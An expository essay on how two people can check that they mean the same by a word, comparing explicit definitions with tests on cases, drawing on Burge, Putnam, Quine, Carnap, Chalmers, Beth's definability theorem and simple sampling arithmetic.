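# How people verify that they mean the same thing by a term: explicit definitions and behavioural tests

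## What is checked, and the two ways of checking

Speakers of one language usually assume that they mean the same things by the same words, and this usually causes no trouble. When something important depends on a word, as it may in a contract or a diagnosis, they may want to check. They can compare explicit definitions, in which each party states in other words the conditions under which the term applies. They can also run a behavioural test, in which both parties consider the same cases and compare how each applies the term, in words or actions. Philosophers have long argued about what either check can prove, and psychologists have more recently measured how people perform on them.

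The two checks can give opposite results. Suppose Ines and Tom both define a sport as a contest under agreed rules that demands skill and exertion. Ines says that chess and darts are not sports, because nobody gets out of breath. Tom says that they are, because a long tournament exhausts the players. They disagree about both cases despite sharing a definition. Ruth and Karim have the reverse problem. They agree that a dozen activities, including football, tennis, rowing and judo, are all sports. But Ruth defines a sport as a contest with rules and a winner, and Karim defines it as strenuous exercise that people do for pleasure. Every activity on their list happens to fit both definitions. They would have disagreed about chess, which fits only Ruth's definition, and hiking, which fits only Karim's.

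Psychologists distinguish a term's intension, the features that a person thinks determine whether it applies, from its extension, the set of things the person applies it to. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) gives the example of "bird", whose intension includes having feathers and hatching from eggs, and whose extension is all the creatures that the person would call birds. Comparing definitions means comparing intensions, whereas a behavioural test compares extensions, using a sample of cases because nobody can go through all of them.

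Philosophers use "intension" and "extension" somewhat differently from psychologists. In the tradition that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, the intension is whatever determines the extension, so the two must correspond. In the psychologists' sense, both are information that a person can supply when asked, and Hampton points out that they may correspond poorly even within one person. The psychologists' sense is the relevant one for checking, because people's answers and actions are the only evidence available.

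Chess and darts are borderline cases of "sport" because competent speakers disagree, or change their minds, about whether the term applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has such cases. In the survey behind YouGov's *Britons say darts and skateboarding are real sports*, 92% of respondents accepted cycling as a sport and 5% rejected it, whereas cue sports such as snooker split them 57% to 37%. About 51% accepted darts, and 21% accepted chess. The pollsters asked about "real" sports, so some respondents may have been judging what deserves respect rather than what the word means. For *Revealing criterial vagueness in inconsistencies* (2019), sixty students judged 132 pairs such as "chess – Sports" in two separate sessions, and the same student's answers often differed between the two.

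Two people can disagree about a borderline case for different reasons, and the reason affects which check will reveal it. *Age-related degree and criteria differences in semantic categorization* (2019) gives the example of three people who disagree about whether chess and hiking are sports. One thinks sports are competitive. The other two think sports take effort, but they differ on whether hiking takes enough. Asking for definitions should reveal that the first person uses a different criterion from the other two. It will probably miss the difference between the other two unless one of them volunteers how much effort is required. Asking them to classify a list of cases works better for finding that difference.

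A behavioural test can also ask either whether chess is a sport or whether a person would ordinarily call chess a sport, and the answers might in principle differ. Hampton (2015), in *Concepts in the Semantic Triangle*, reports an unpublished study that he ran with Danièle Dubois on students in France, using eight categories with 24 items in each. One group judged whether each item belonged in the category, and another judged whether they would spontaneously use the category word for it. The two sets of answers correlated almost perfectly, so the choice of question seems to make little difference for everyday categories of this kind.

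### Three things that "the same meaning" can require

When Ines and Tom ask whether they mean the same by "sport", they might be asking any of three questions. The first is whether they both use the word with its public meaning, the one it has in their language, which an individual speaker can get wrong. The second is whether they have the same personal conception of sport, that is, whether the same features and examples come to mind with the same weight. The third is whether they apply the word alike in the cases that matter for some purpose. If they sit on a committee that gives grants to sports clubs, and this year's applicants are a football club, a swimming club and a judo club, they only need to agree that those three activities are sports. If a darts club applied, they would need to agree about darts too.

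Each of these calls for a different check. To find out whether two people share a public meaning, we have to compare them with a standard outside the pair, since both may have the meaning wrong. The standard depends on the word. For "snake", Hampton argues, the natural standard is the actual class of snakes, about which biologists can discover things that nobody knew. For "beige", no such class exists apart from human judgement, so the standard is what most speakers would accept. For some terms, an authority sets the meaning. For the offence of receiving stolen goods, for example, an English court requires that the accused received the goods, that someone had already stolen them, and that the accused knew this at the time.

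These standards allow for different mistakes. A whole society can have a false idea of disease, such as that witchcraft causes it, but it would be odd to say that everyone in that society has the wrong meaning for their own word "disease".

A check on personal conceptions has to compare much more and will rarely find an exact match. In work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that Hampton reviews, students judged how typical various items were of a category such as sport, and later judged them again. The correlation between a student's own two sets of judgements settled at around 0.8, but between two different students it was only 0.3 to 0.6. So people's conceptions are fairly stable and to some degree their own. The names people give things can also be a poor guide to their conceptions. Barbara Malt and colleagues showed photographs of bottles, jars, boxes and other containers to speakers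 of English, Chinese and Spanish. Hampton reports that the three groups largely agreed on which objects were similar, with correlations above 0.9, but named them quite differently, with correlations of only 0.35 to 0.55.

Sameness for a purpose is the easiest to establish. The parties pick the cases likely to come up and compare their verdicts on those. Ruth and Karim's dozen activities would be enough for a shop deciding which kit to stock. The result doesn't guarantee agreement on cases the parties left out, and they must foresee which cases will matter.

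### Sharing a meaning while getting it wrong

In *Individualism and the mental*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (1979) uses a well-known thought experiment to explore the gap between public meaning and personal conception. A patient has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, for example that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with the thigh.

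Before the correction, the patient would have failed both checks against his doctor. He applied "arthritis" to a case that the doctor rejects, and he did not know the requirement that rules the case out. Burge nevertheless holds that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. The patient's reaction fits this reading, since he takes the doctor to have told him something about the condition he was worried about, and does not insist that he has arthritis in his own sense of the word.

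Burge then imagines the patient with the same body, history and pains, having heard and spoken the same words, but living in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments as well as to inflamed joints. In that community, Burge argues, the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because the word he picked up there means something else. Until the doctor replies, the patient answers every question the same way in both communities. If Burge is right, no test of the patient alone could reveal which public meaning his word has.

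Not all philosophers accept Burge's conclusion. One could say that the patient had his own concept, which covered ailments in the thigh, and that he spoke truly until the doctor persuaded him to use the word differently. Tests on the patient could then still reveal what he meant, but the doctor would not have corrected a belief, which is surely what both of them thought was happening. Another reply is that the patient made an ordinary medical mistake rather than a mistake about language, so the case shows less about word meaning than Burge supposes.

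Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), had already given a reason why speakers can be ignorant in this way and still use a word successfully. He admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that he has the same idea of both, that of a common deciduous tree. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because he relies on other people who can tell the difference. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and care whether the gold is real, but only a few need to know how to test it, and the rest can use the word "gold" because those few exist. He conjectures that every linguistic community has some terms of this kind.

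Two laypeople can therefore pass both checks with each other and still mean different things. Putnam imagines a planet much like Earth where English speakers have switched the words "aluminum" and "molybdenum", and where pots and pans are made of molybdenum. He supposes that a metallurgist from either planet could easily tell the two metals apart, but a layperson could not. An ordinary cook from each planet would describe "aluminum" in the same way and point to the same pots, although one cook's word refers to aluminum and the other's to molybdenum. A check on words like these needs to include experts, because their usage settles what the words refer to.

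How far this division of labour goes depends on the word. Putnam himself says that "chair" involves none, and "sport" seems to involve none either. Hampton remarks that there appears to be no higher authority to appeal to about trampolining. If Ines and Tom want to know whether darts is a sport, the public meaning of the word may not settle it. Even within medicine the experts' role varies. Malaria is infection by a particular parasite, so a doctor can be mistaken about a case that has all the usual symptoms. But Hampton thinks doctors could not turn out to have always used "arthritis" incorrectly, because that diagnosis goes little further than the inflamed joints themselves.

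### How much sameness communication needs

Some philosophers think that people can communicate only if their concepts are identical. Their argument, which Hampton takes from Georges Rey, is called the publicity constraint. It holds that two people with different concepts could never resolve a factual dispute that depended on those concepts, because they would be talking about different things. In Hampton's example, a zookeeper named Joanna believes that snakes are dry to the touch, and Katy believes that they are slimy. If each woman's concept of a snake were everything she believes about snakes, they would have different concepts and nothing to disagree about. That is hard to accept, since touching a snake would show that Katy is wrong.

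Rey's remedy is to separate the concept, which both women share, from the conception, which is each woman's own set of beliefs about it. What makes them share the concept need not be inside their heads. In *Concepts*, Rey (1998) describes recent philosophers as holding that people share the concept of water by interacting in certain ways with H2O and by deferring to experts about it. This view applies the lesson of Putnam and Burge to disagreement. To confirm that two speakers share a concept in this sense, a person has to look at what they are talking about and whom they would defer to, and may disregard many differences in their beliefs.

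The opposing view is that communication can succeed if meanings overlap enough. In *When Does Communication Succeed?* (2020), Pagin starts by observing that speakers of the same language differ even over whether the hand is part of the arm, and that such differences rarely come to light in normal conversation. He asks whether communication fails in these cases or whether some differences do not matter, depending on what the context requires. The difference does not matter for "She waved her arm", but it may matter when a surgeon who has just stitched a patient's palm says "Keep the arm dry".

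The same holds for words that a listener only half knows. A visitor who hears "wait for me under the rowan" in a yard with one tree needs to know only that a rowan is a tree. A gardener told to cut down the rowan and spare the ash needs to know enough to tell them apart. On this view, the amount of shared meaning that communication requires varies, and understanding a word on one occasion is weak evidence of understanding it on the next.

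The two views conflict less than they appear to. The publicity constraint concerns what must hold for two people to disagree about the same thing, and Joanna and Katy can meet it even if their beliefs about snakes differ widely. The overlap view concerns whether an utterance succeeds. The views do diverge for words like "sport" and "arm", where neither nature nor experts fix a common subject for the two speakers. An identical concept is then difficult to achieve or even to test for, and matching verdicts on the relevant cases may be the most that anyone can reasonably require.

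### What could count as evidence

Philosophical argument can show that a check is unable to prove something, however carefully people carry it out. A single coherent example is enough, so Putnam's imaginary planet does not have to exist. Experiments are needed to measure how often real speakers are in such a position, and they can do so at least for the people and words tested, often students judging everyday categories. Professional practice adds cases in which mistakes have serious consequences. Lawyers and psychiatrists have spent decades revising their definitions, and the methods they have kept are some evidence of what works, although they seldom tested those methods against alternatives.

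Tests of AI systems are the newest kind. A tester can ask a language model for a definition, give it thousands of cases and repeat the test with different wording, which no human subject would tolerate. Such a test can show how consistent the model's answers are and how closely they match people's. Scores alone do not establish whether a model that gives the right answers also shares the public meaning of a word, as Burge's patient does despite giving a wrong answer.

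## What agreement on a definition proves

Leila and Owen are counting the households in a street, and Leila suspects that they are counting differently. She asks Owen what he means by a household, and he says everyone who lives at one address. Leila has been treating people as a household only if they also eat together. They look for a case that fits his definition but not hers, and think of four students who share a flat but cook and eat separately. Owen would record one household there and Leila four. They adopt her definition. Owen then asks how often people have to eat together, and they add "on most days".

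In the simplest form of the check, each party states a definition, preferably before hearing the other's, since it is easy to agree to a definition one would never have given. They compare the conditions one by one. Where the wording differs, they look for a case that fits one definition but not the other, to see whether the difference matters. They then accept one version or amend it until both agree to the same sentence. How much this proves depends on what they wanted the definition for and whether they understand its words in the same way.

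### Kinds of definition

People define words for different reasons. David Hitchcock (2020) mentions explaining an unfamiliar word to a child, making a vague term precise, stipulating a usage and advocating a position.

A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning without claiming that anyone used it that way before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, and nobody can object that this misdescribes how people use the word. Leila and Owen's "on most days" is also a stipulation. It gives them a local definition, a special meaning that one document or community gives to a word. Their agreement creates a shared meaning for the count, but it is no evidence that they shared one before they agreed. The shared meaning may not last, either, as David Chalmers remarks in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) that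 stipulated terms quickly take on lives of their own.

A reporting definition aims to match existing usage, so it can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes degrees of fit. "The first President of the United States" picks out George Washington, but somebody else could have held the office first. "H2O" fits water better, since on a widely held view nothing else could be water, but it still does not give the ordinary sense of the word. Two people may therefore agree on a definition that fits every existing case and still disagree about a new one. They may also agree on a wrong definition, as Ines and Tom would if both said that every sport involves a ball.

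Some definitions, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explications, keep the uses of a word that matter for some purpose and stipulate the rest. For example, mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This preserves the one fact they need, that two pairs are identical only if their first members match and their second members match. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which nobody had thought about pairs before, but mathematicians accept this.

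An operational definition ties a term to a test. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is the same thing as the set of operations used to apply it. Defining length then means describing how to lay a measuring rod along an object and count how many times it fits. People who accept such a definition have also agreed on a behavioural test, so they can check whether they understood each other by measuring the same table and comparing their results.

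Bridgman accepted that different operations strictly define different concepts of length, even when they give the same number. Astronomers cannot lay rods between stars, so they rely on light, and on his view their concept of length differs from the one based on rods. Most people would rather say that these are two ways of measuring one thing, and that one may be more accurate, but this is hard to say if the concept is nothing more than the test. We also have to describe tests in words, and two people can differ over whether a tape is taut or a rod is straight.

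### What one sentence can do

Ruth and Karim agreed that football, judo and ten other activities are sports, and they could have agreed on many more without discovering how differently they understood the word. Exchanging definitions would have shown them that Ruth requires a winner and Karim requires exertion. The best reason for comparing definitions is that it reveals a large difference at once, before a case arises where the difference matters, and shows the parties what the difference is.

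A definition also covers cases that nobody has listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a large mystery how a little information about a word enables us to understand endlessly many sentences containing it. Logicians have a strict version of the idea, called eliminability, which requires a definition to provide a way to turn every sentence containing the term into an equivalent one without it. For example, two people are first cousins once removed if a parent of one is a sibling of a grandparent of the other. Anyone who has learned this can apply it to any family, which no finite list of cousins would allow. Two people who have learned it will get the same answers as long as they agree about who is whose parent and sibling.

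Ordinary speakers are less strict than logicians about general statements. Hampton, in *How do people use and appraise concepts?*, reports that everyone agrees that a chair is a kind of furniture, but many accept that a child's car seat is a chair and is not furniture. They seem to treat the general statement as a claim about what is normal, like "birds can fly". Two people who agree to a definition in this way may each be allowing for different exceptions.

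Vague wording causes a worse problem. Hampton notes that mediators look for wording vague enough for each side to believe it meets their goals. The parties then accept the sentence only because they understand it differently, and both will sincerely say "yes" if asked whether they agree.

### When the other words settle the matter

Suppose Leila thinks people live where they usually sleep, and Owen thinks they live where they receive their post. They have agreed on a definition of "household" that contains "live", but they still mean different things by "household". They could go on to define "live", but that definition would contain further words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bertrand Russell's view that definitions, if pushed back far enough, must end in ostensive ones, which give a word its meaning by pointing to something. But people can misunderstand pointing too. In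 *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone defining "two" by pointing at two nuts, and a learner who thinks "two" is the name of that group of nuts. Eventually people have to rely on shared words that they haven't defined.

If they do share all the other words, logic gives an exact account of when this is enough. Let L be the vocabulary that Leila and Owen share, P the term in doubt, and T(P) everything they both accept that involves P. Now write Owen's version of the term as P′, so that he accepts T(P′), the same statements with a mark added. The rest of the vocabulary fixes the term if the two versions must apply to the same things:

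T(P) ∪ T(P′) ⊨ ∀x (P(x) ↔ P′(x))

The symbol ⊨ means that the right side is true whenever everything on the left is true. *On Free Description Logics with Definite Descriptions* (2021) uses the same device as a practical test: rename every symbol outside the shared vocabulary, and ask whether the original and the copy must coincide. The term has an explicit definition, on the other hand, if some condition φ, written entirely in the shared vocabulary, is equivalent to it:

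T(P) ⊨ ∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x))

Suppose Leila and Owen already mean the same thing by "parent" and "female". They both accept that every mother is female and somebody's parent, that every parent is a mother or a father, and that no father is female. None of these statements is a definition of "mother". But anyone Leila calls a mother is female and a parent, so Owen must call her a mother or a father, and he cannot call her a father. The same reasoning applies with Leila and Owen swapped. The shared words therefore determine who is a mother, and the explicit definition is easy to find. It says that x is a mother if and only if x is female and is somebody's parent.

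"Favourite child", by contrast, cannot be defined using only "parent" and "female". Leila and Owen might agree that a favourite child is always a child of the parent in question, and that every parent has exactly one. Dana has two daughters, Eve and Fay. Either could be her favourite without contradicting what Leila and Owen have agreed or changing who is female and who is whose parent. A condition that uses only "parent" and "female" would therefore be true of Eve in both cases or false of her in both, but she is Dana's favourite in only one.

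This way of showing that a definition is impossible is called Padoa's method, after the Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa, who described it in 1900. To use it, one constructs two situations in which every accepted statement is true and the shared words apply to exactly the same things, but the disputed term applies to different things. *Tarski on Padoa's method* (Hodges, 2007) discusses a surprising example that Adolf Lindenbaum gave in 1926. Two people might agree, for every four points on a line, whether the first two are as far apart as the last two. They could still disagree about which points lie between which others, because the points can be rearranged in a way that preserves which distances are equal but scrambles the order.

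Padoa's method can prove that there is no definition. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some" in which "every" and "some" range over individual things. According to Beth's definability theorem,

if T(P) ∪ T(P′) ⊨ ∀x (P(x) ↔ P′(x)), then some φ in the vocabulary L satisfies T(P) ⊨ ∀x (P(x) ↔ φ(x)).

If the rest of the vocabulary fixes how a term applies, then the term has an explicit definition in that vocabulary. So two people who share a term purely through their other words can write down what they share.

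One proof also shows where the definition comes from. It uses a theorem that William Craig published in 1957: if one first-order statement implies another, there is a third that follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary those two share. In an example from *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025), "There are cats, and every cat is big and green" implies "Something big is a cat or a dog". The third statement is "There is a big cat", which mentions neither greenness nor dogs.

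Suppose now that Leila's term and Owen's must coincide, and treat T(P) as one long sentence. If Leila's statements are true and some individual c is P, it follows that c is P′ provided that Owen's statements are true as well:

T(P) ∧ P(c) ⊨ T(P′) → P′(c)

By Craig's theorem, the first side implies some condition φ(c) that implies the second side and uses only the words Leila and Owen share. So Leila's statements imply that every P satisfies φ, and Owen's imply that whatever satisfies φ is P′. Owen's statements are the same as Leila's except that P′ replaces P, so hers also imply that whatever satisfies φ is P, and his that every P′ satisfies φ. φ is therefore the definition they were looking for.

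All of this assumes that people already share the rest of the vocabulary. If Owen counts step-parents as parents and Leila does not, they can accept the same definition of "mother" and still disagree about whether a stepmother is one. Beth's theorem does not apply to them, because it requires "parent" to apply to the same people for both. It can settle whether they share one remaining term, but only if they are already known to share the others.

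Whether the theorem holds also depends on the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it fails in second-order logic, where "every" may range over properties as well as things. It can fail in weaker languages too. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung, Koopmann and Knorr, 2025) describes description logics, restricted languages in which experts write down the concepts of a field such as biology or medicine so that different parties can share them. A basic description logic can express that someone has an employer and a landlord, but not that the same person is both. *Living Without Beth and Craig* (2020) contains an example with this structure, in which the facts about two relations fix what a term applies to, but no definition in the language can capture the term. English can express that the employer and the landlord are the same person, but it is not first-order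 logic either, and many of its words have borderline cases, so the theorem is at best an idealised model of what happens when two people define a word.

### Shared meaning or shared belief

Even if people share the defining words, it's not obvious what it means for a definition to give the meaning of a term. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that nobody had given a non-circular explanation of this.

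"Bachelor" and "unmarried man" are supposed to be synonyms, but it takes more than applying to the same people to make them so. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" also apply to the same animals, or so Quine supposes, yet they differ in meaning. A dictionary does not help, because lexicographers report synonymy that they believe already exists. If a language only describes what is true of what, even the heart and kidney phrases can be exchanged in any sentence without making a true sentence false. They can't be exchanged this way once the language contains "necessarily", because it is necessary that all bachelors are unmarried men, but not that all creatures with hearts have kidneys. Quine objects that "necessarily" here has to mean something like "true in virtue of meaning", or analytic, and philosophers had already used synonymy to explain analytic truths, as those that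 become truths of logic when we replace synonyms with synonyms.

Quine made an exception for new abbreviations, which are synonymous with what they abbreviate because someone has just made them so. His argument therefore applies to definitions that report existing usage, not to stipulations. If two people both say that a sport is a contest demanding exertion, they may be revealing what they mean by "sport", or they may share a belief about sports. Quine doubted that there is a principled difference between the two. The history of medicine gives some support to this doubt. Two doctors of an earlier century might have agreed that malaria is a fever caused by the bad air of marshes. When researchers found the parasite, doctors kept the word but dropped that definition.

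*In Defense of a Dogma* (1956), by H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson, replies to Quine. They imagine someone claiming that a neighbour's three-year-old child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic. We would not believe it, but we would know what evidence would prove us wrong. If someone claimed instead that the child was an adult, and insisted that this was no joke or figure of speech, we would conclude that he was using "adult" in some other way. People readily distinguish these two kinds of claim and mostly agree about new examples, which would be strange if there were no difference between them. Grice and Strawson also think that Quine asks too much of an explanation, because many respectable notions belong to a family whose members we can explain only in terms of one another. They add that if it made no sense to say that two sentences mean the same, it would hardly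 make sense to say that a sentence means anything.

This seems right about clear cases, and it is enough to defend most everyday definitions, but it helps less with the words people argue about. When Ines hears Tom say that chess is a sport, her reaction is a mix of disbelief and incomprehension. If two people agree on a sentence about such a word, that is evidence that they share something, but asking them for definitions may not reveal how much of it is meaning and how much is opinion.

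### Cases that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out another limit in *Verifiability* (1945). Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Or suppose a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Our existing definitions would not tell us whether to call these things a cat and gold, because nobody had thought of such cases. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness, which we can reduce by giving more exact rules. He thought that however exact the rules become, unforeseen cases remain possible for most words that describe the world, though not for mathematical terms.

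The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In a 1958 article he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart described a core of settled cases surrounded by a penumbra, where the word itself does not settle the case and a judge has to choose. A council could define "vehicle", which would settle the cases it had in mind. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle on any definition, but it is doubtful that anyone who voted for the rule meant to exclude a monument.

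Words can also have several definitions that nobody has needed to choose between. D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, recalls presenting a definition of manipulation as intentional, covertly non-cooperative influence. Audience members objected that manipulation need not be intentional, or offered other counterexamples, and he estimates that the literature contains about 20 rival definitions. In his view, these agree on most ordinary cases and differ only in edge cases, where English usage doesn't determine which one to choose. He doubts that one definition is correct and merely hard to discover, because different groups of English speakers use such words differently, so their conventions could hardly single one out.

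His argument is more persuasive for "manipulation" than for "malaria", where discovering the underlying cause can show that everyone was wrong. But it explains why people who accept the same definition can later disagree in good faith. Leila and Owen's definition does not settle how to record a nurse who sleeps at one address during the week and another at weekends, and eats with different people at each. If they record her differently, neither has broken or misunderstood their agreement, because they had not yet agreed on how to treat such a case.

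### Making the word precise, or doing without it

One response is to refine the definition only as far as the occasion requires. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess called this precization. One expression is a precization of another if it rules out some of the reasonable interpretations and adds no new ones. If I(E) is the set of reasonable interpretations of an expression E, then U is a precization of T when I(U) is a proper subset of I(T):

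I(U) ⊊ I(T)

"Eat together on most days" might mean sharing at least one meal on four or more days of every week, or on more than half the days in a year. Both are precizations of the phrase. A couple who spend the summer apart but otherwise eat together every day would meet only the second, so a survey of holiday homes ought to choose between them, but for a survey of most streets the choice would be a waste of time.

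The method requires somebody to think of the competing interpretations, and people tend to overlook interpretations that differ from their own. Naess also recognised that a speaker may have had none of them in mind, which he called a limit on the speaker's definiteness of intention. If Owen has never considered couples who are apart all summer, he can still say which interpretation he meant, but he will be deciding that now. His decision can guide how he counts the next street, but it is poor evidence of how he counted the last one.

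Chalmers suggests instead that people stop using the word. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People who agree about how both of them moved still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what they mean by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if that means passing from its north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then beside it and then behind it.

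In what Chalmers calls the method of elimination, the parties ban the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the facts, and if they don't, it was probably verbal. People who argue about whether a defendant is a murderer usually also disagree about whether he used the knife. But those arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else except how astronomers ought to use the word.

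When the parties have definitions, Chalmers offers a quicker version. One person might define freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask what they still disagree about. If one thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom₂ and the other does not, they have found a better question. If they agree about what each kind of freedom is worth, they have been arguing about which one to call "freedom".

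One advantage of the method over comparing definitions is that it works even when the parties have none. Chalmers quotes *Moby-Dick*, whose narrator insists, against the biologist Linnaeus, that the whale is a fish. The narrator grants that whales have lungs and warm blood. He and Linnaeus may agree about all the relevant facts even though neither could give a clear definition of "fish". The method also works if both parties defer to their community, so that the word has the same public meaning for both, as "arthritis" does for Burge's patient and his doctor. Chalmers also argues that the method does not rely on analytic truths. We can recognise a particular dispute as verbal without claiming that there is any sentence all competent speakers must accept. So the method can withstand much of Quine's criticism.

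Finding that a dispute is verbal does not always end it. If Leila and Owen agree about who sleeps and eats where but still get different totals, they have to settle on one usage, because someone will add the totals together. Chalmers makes the same point about laws and contracts. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that the method assumes we control what our words mean and doesn't explain what makes two uses of a word concern the same topic. Someone who cares about freedom may reasonably ask whether freedom₁ is freedom at all. Chalmers answers that once the parties agree about the value and other properties of freedom₁ and freedom₂, only a question about usage remains. That seems fair if the aim is to find out whether two people disagree about anything besides usage, but it doesn't tell them which of the two the public word "freedom" refers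 to.

A more practical weakness of the method as a check on meaning is that people use it when they disagree. Two friends who both want to "save democracy" have no reason to ban the word. D'Ambrosio, who uses this example, borrows Steffen Koch's phrase "merely verbal agreement" for agreement that exists only because the parties understand a word differently. Chalmers recognises the possibility too. The friends could still each say what they want to save without using "democracy", but they would have to suspect a difference first, and their substitute words might conceal another one. Chalmers's remedy for a doubtful substitute is to ban that word as well and continue.

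This cannot go on indefinitely, because a language has only so many words. Two people might agree about all of an act's consequences and the intentions behind it, but disagree about whether it is right. They ban "right" and find that they disagree about whether one ought to do it. They ban "ought" and soon have no words left to state the disagreement, although it hardly seems to have disappeared. Chalmers thinks that a few concepts, perhaps including those of "ought", "exist" and "conscious", are bedrock, meaning that we cannot explain disputes about them in more basic terms. Others reply that our concepts are interconnected and none is bedrock, and he admits that he has no conclusive argument against them. He also has no foolproof way of telling which concepts are bedrock. So when two people run out of substitutes for a word, they may still disagree about something real, or they may just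 have been using the word differently, and asking for another definition will not tell them which.

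## What agreement on cases proves

When Leila and Owen run out of words to explain "live", they can still go along the street, say who lives in each flat and compare their answers. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein gives a reason to think that this is more than a substitute for a definition. He says that people must agree in their judgements as well as their definitions if they are to communicate through language. He compares this with measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from getting results, but fairly constant results are part of what we call measuring. If two people hardly ever got the same length for the same table, we would doubt that either of them was measuring anything.

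People can mean the same thing by a word without agreeing about every case. Ines and Tom can argue about whether darts is a sport only because they agree that football is one and sleeping is not. Wittgenstein argues that without a great deal of agreement in judgements, there would be no common language in which to say something true or false. He does not conclude that human agreement decides what is true. Because a shared language depends on this agreement, how people use a word is a strong test of whether they mean the same thing by it. For example, a child who picks out all the chairs in a room has a better claim to understand "chair" than one who recites a definition but points to the lamp.

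### Asking about imagined cases

*Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap, 1955) describes how a linguist who knows no German could use the test to learn how a man called Karl uses the language. The linguist finds out which things Karl will call "Hund", which he refuses to call that, and which he will neither accept nor reject. The size of the last group indicates how vague the word is for him. The linguist can make mistakes, since Karl may misunderstand the question or be wrong about the thing in front of him, and any conclusion about untested things is as uncertain as other generalisations. But Carnap thinks nobody rejects the method for that reason.

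A harder problem remains even if the linguist makes no such mistakes. Two linguists might agree on exactly which animals Karl calls "Pferd", yet one writes "horse" in his dictionary and the other "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, no actual animal can show which entry is right. Quine had argued that without a definition of synonymy, lexicographers have nothing to be right or wrong about when they choose between such entries.

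Carnap replies that the linguists should ask about possible cases as well as actual ones. They can describe an animal like a horse with one horn on its forehead, or show Karl a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". A "yes" supports translating the word as "horse or unicorn", and a "no" supports "horse". Carnap also imagines a dictionary that swaps the German words for "unicorn" and "goblin". Neither word applies to anything, so the swap creates no errors about actual objects, but he doubts that anyone who had learned both languages by using them would accept it.

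Carnap defines the intension of a word for a speaker as the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. The speaker need not be able to state this condition, because it can be inferred from their judgements about which objects the word applies to. A behavioural test can therefore give evidence about intensions as well as extensions, provided it includes imagined cases.

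Imagined cases also make words look vaguer. Carnap notes that hardly any animal now alive is a borderline case of "Mensch", German for "human being", but Karl may have no idea what to call a creature halfway between a man and a lion, because he has never had a reason to decide. Carnap concludes that Karl does not completely understand his own word. If two people give different verdicts on such a creature, they may just have decided differently on the spot, as Owen would have to if someone asked him about couples who spend the summer apart. Questions about imagined cases also depend on the other words used to describe them. A picture can replace "horn" and "forehead", but it would be hard to draw a household whose members eat together on most days.

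Carnap then applies the method to a robot. The robot is given a predicate, along with either an object to look at or a description on a punched card, and it answers yes or no, or abstains. An investigator could question it as the linguist questioned Karl, but someone who has the blueprint could instead calculate how it would respond. Carnap regards the calculation as more powerful, because it can give a general answer instead of one verdict at a time. It can even cover physically impossible things, such as liquid iron at 60°F. Nobody can put that in front of the robot, but an investigator can calculate how it would respond to a card describing it. In principle the same could be done for Karl's nervous system, though Carnap says that the physiology of his day was not advanced enough. An investigator who can't calculate the answers has to rely on a sample of them.

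### What a run of agreements is worth

How much a sample proves is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that Leila and Owen would give different verdicts on a share *e* of some large collection of cases. If they pick *n* of those cases at random, the probability that they agree on all of them is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If two people would differ on 5% of cases, the probability that they agree on 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. So 59 straight agreements support a disagreement rate below 5% at the conventional 95% confidence level. To support a rate below 1%, they need 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number required is 3 divided by the rate they want to exclude. If they disagree once, they need 93 cases instead of 59 to support a rate below 5%.

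The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If pairs of people who differ on 5% of cases or more all took the test, fewer than one pair in twenty would pass. The chance that a pair who pass differ on less than 5% of cases also depends on how likely they were to differ by that little before the test, so it may not be 95%.

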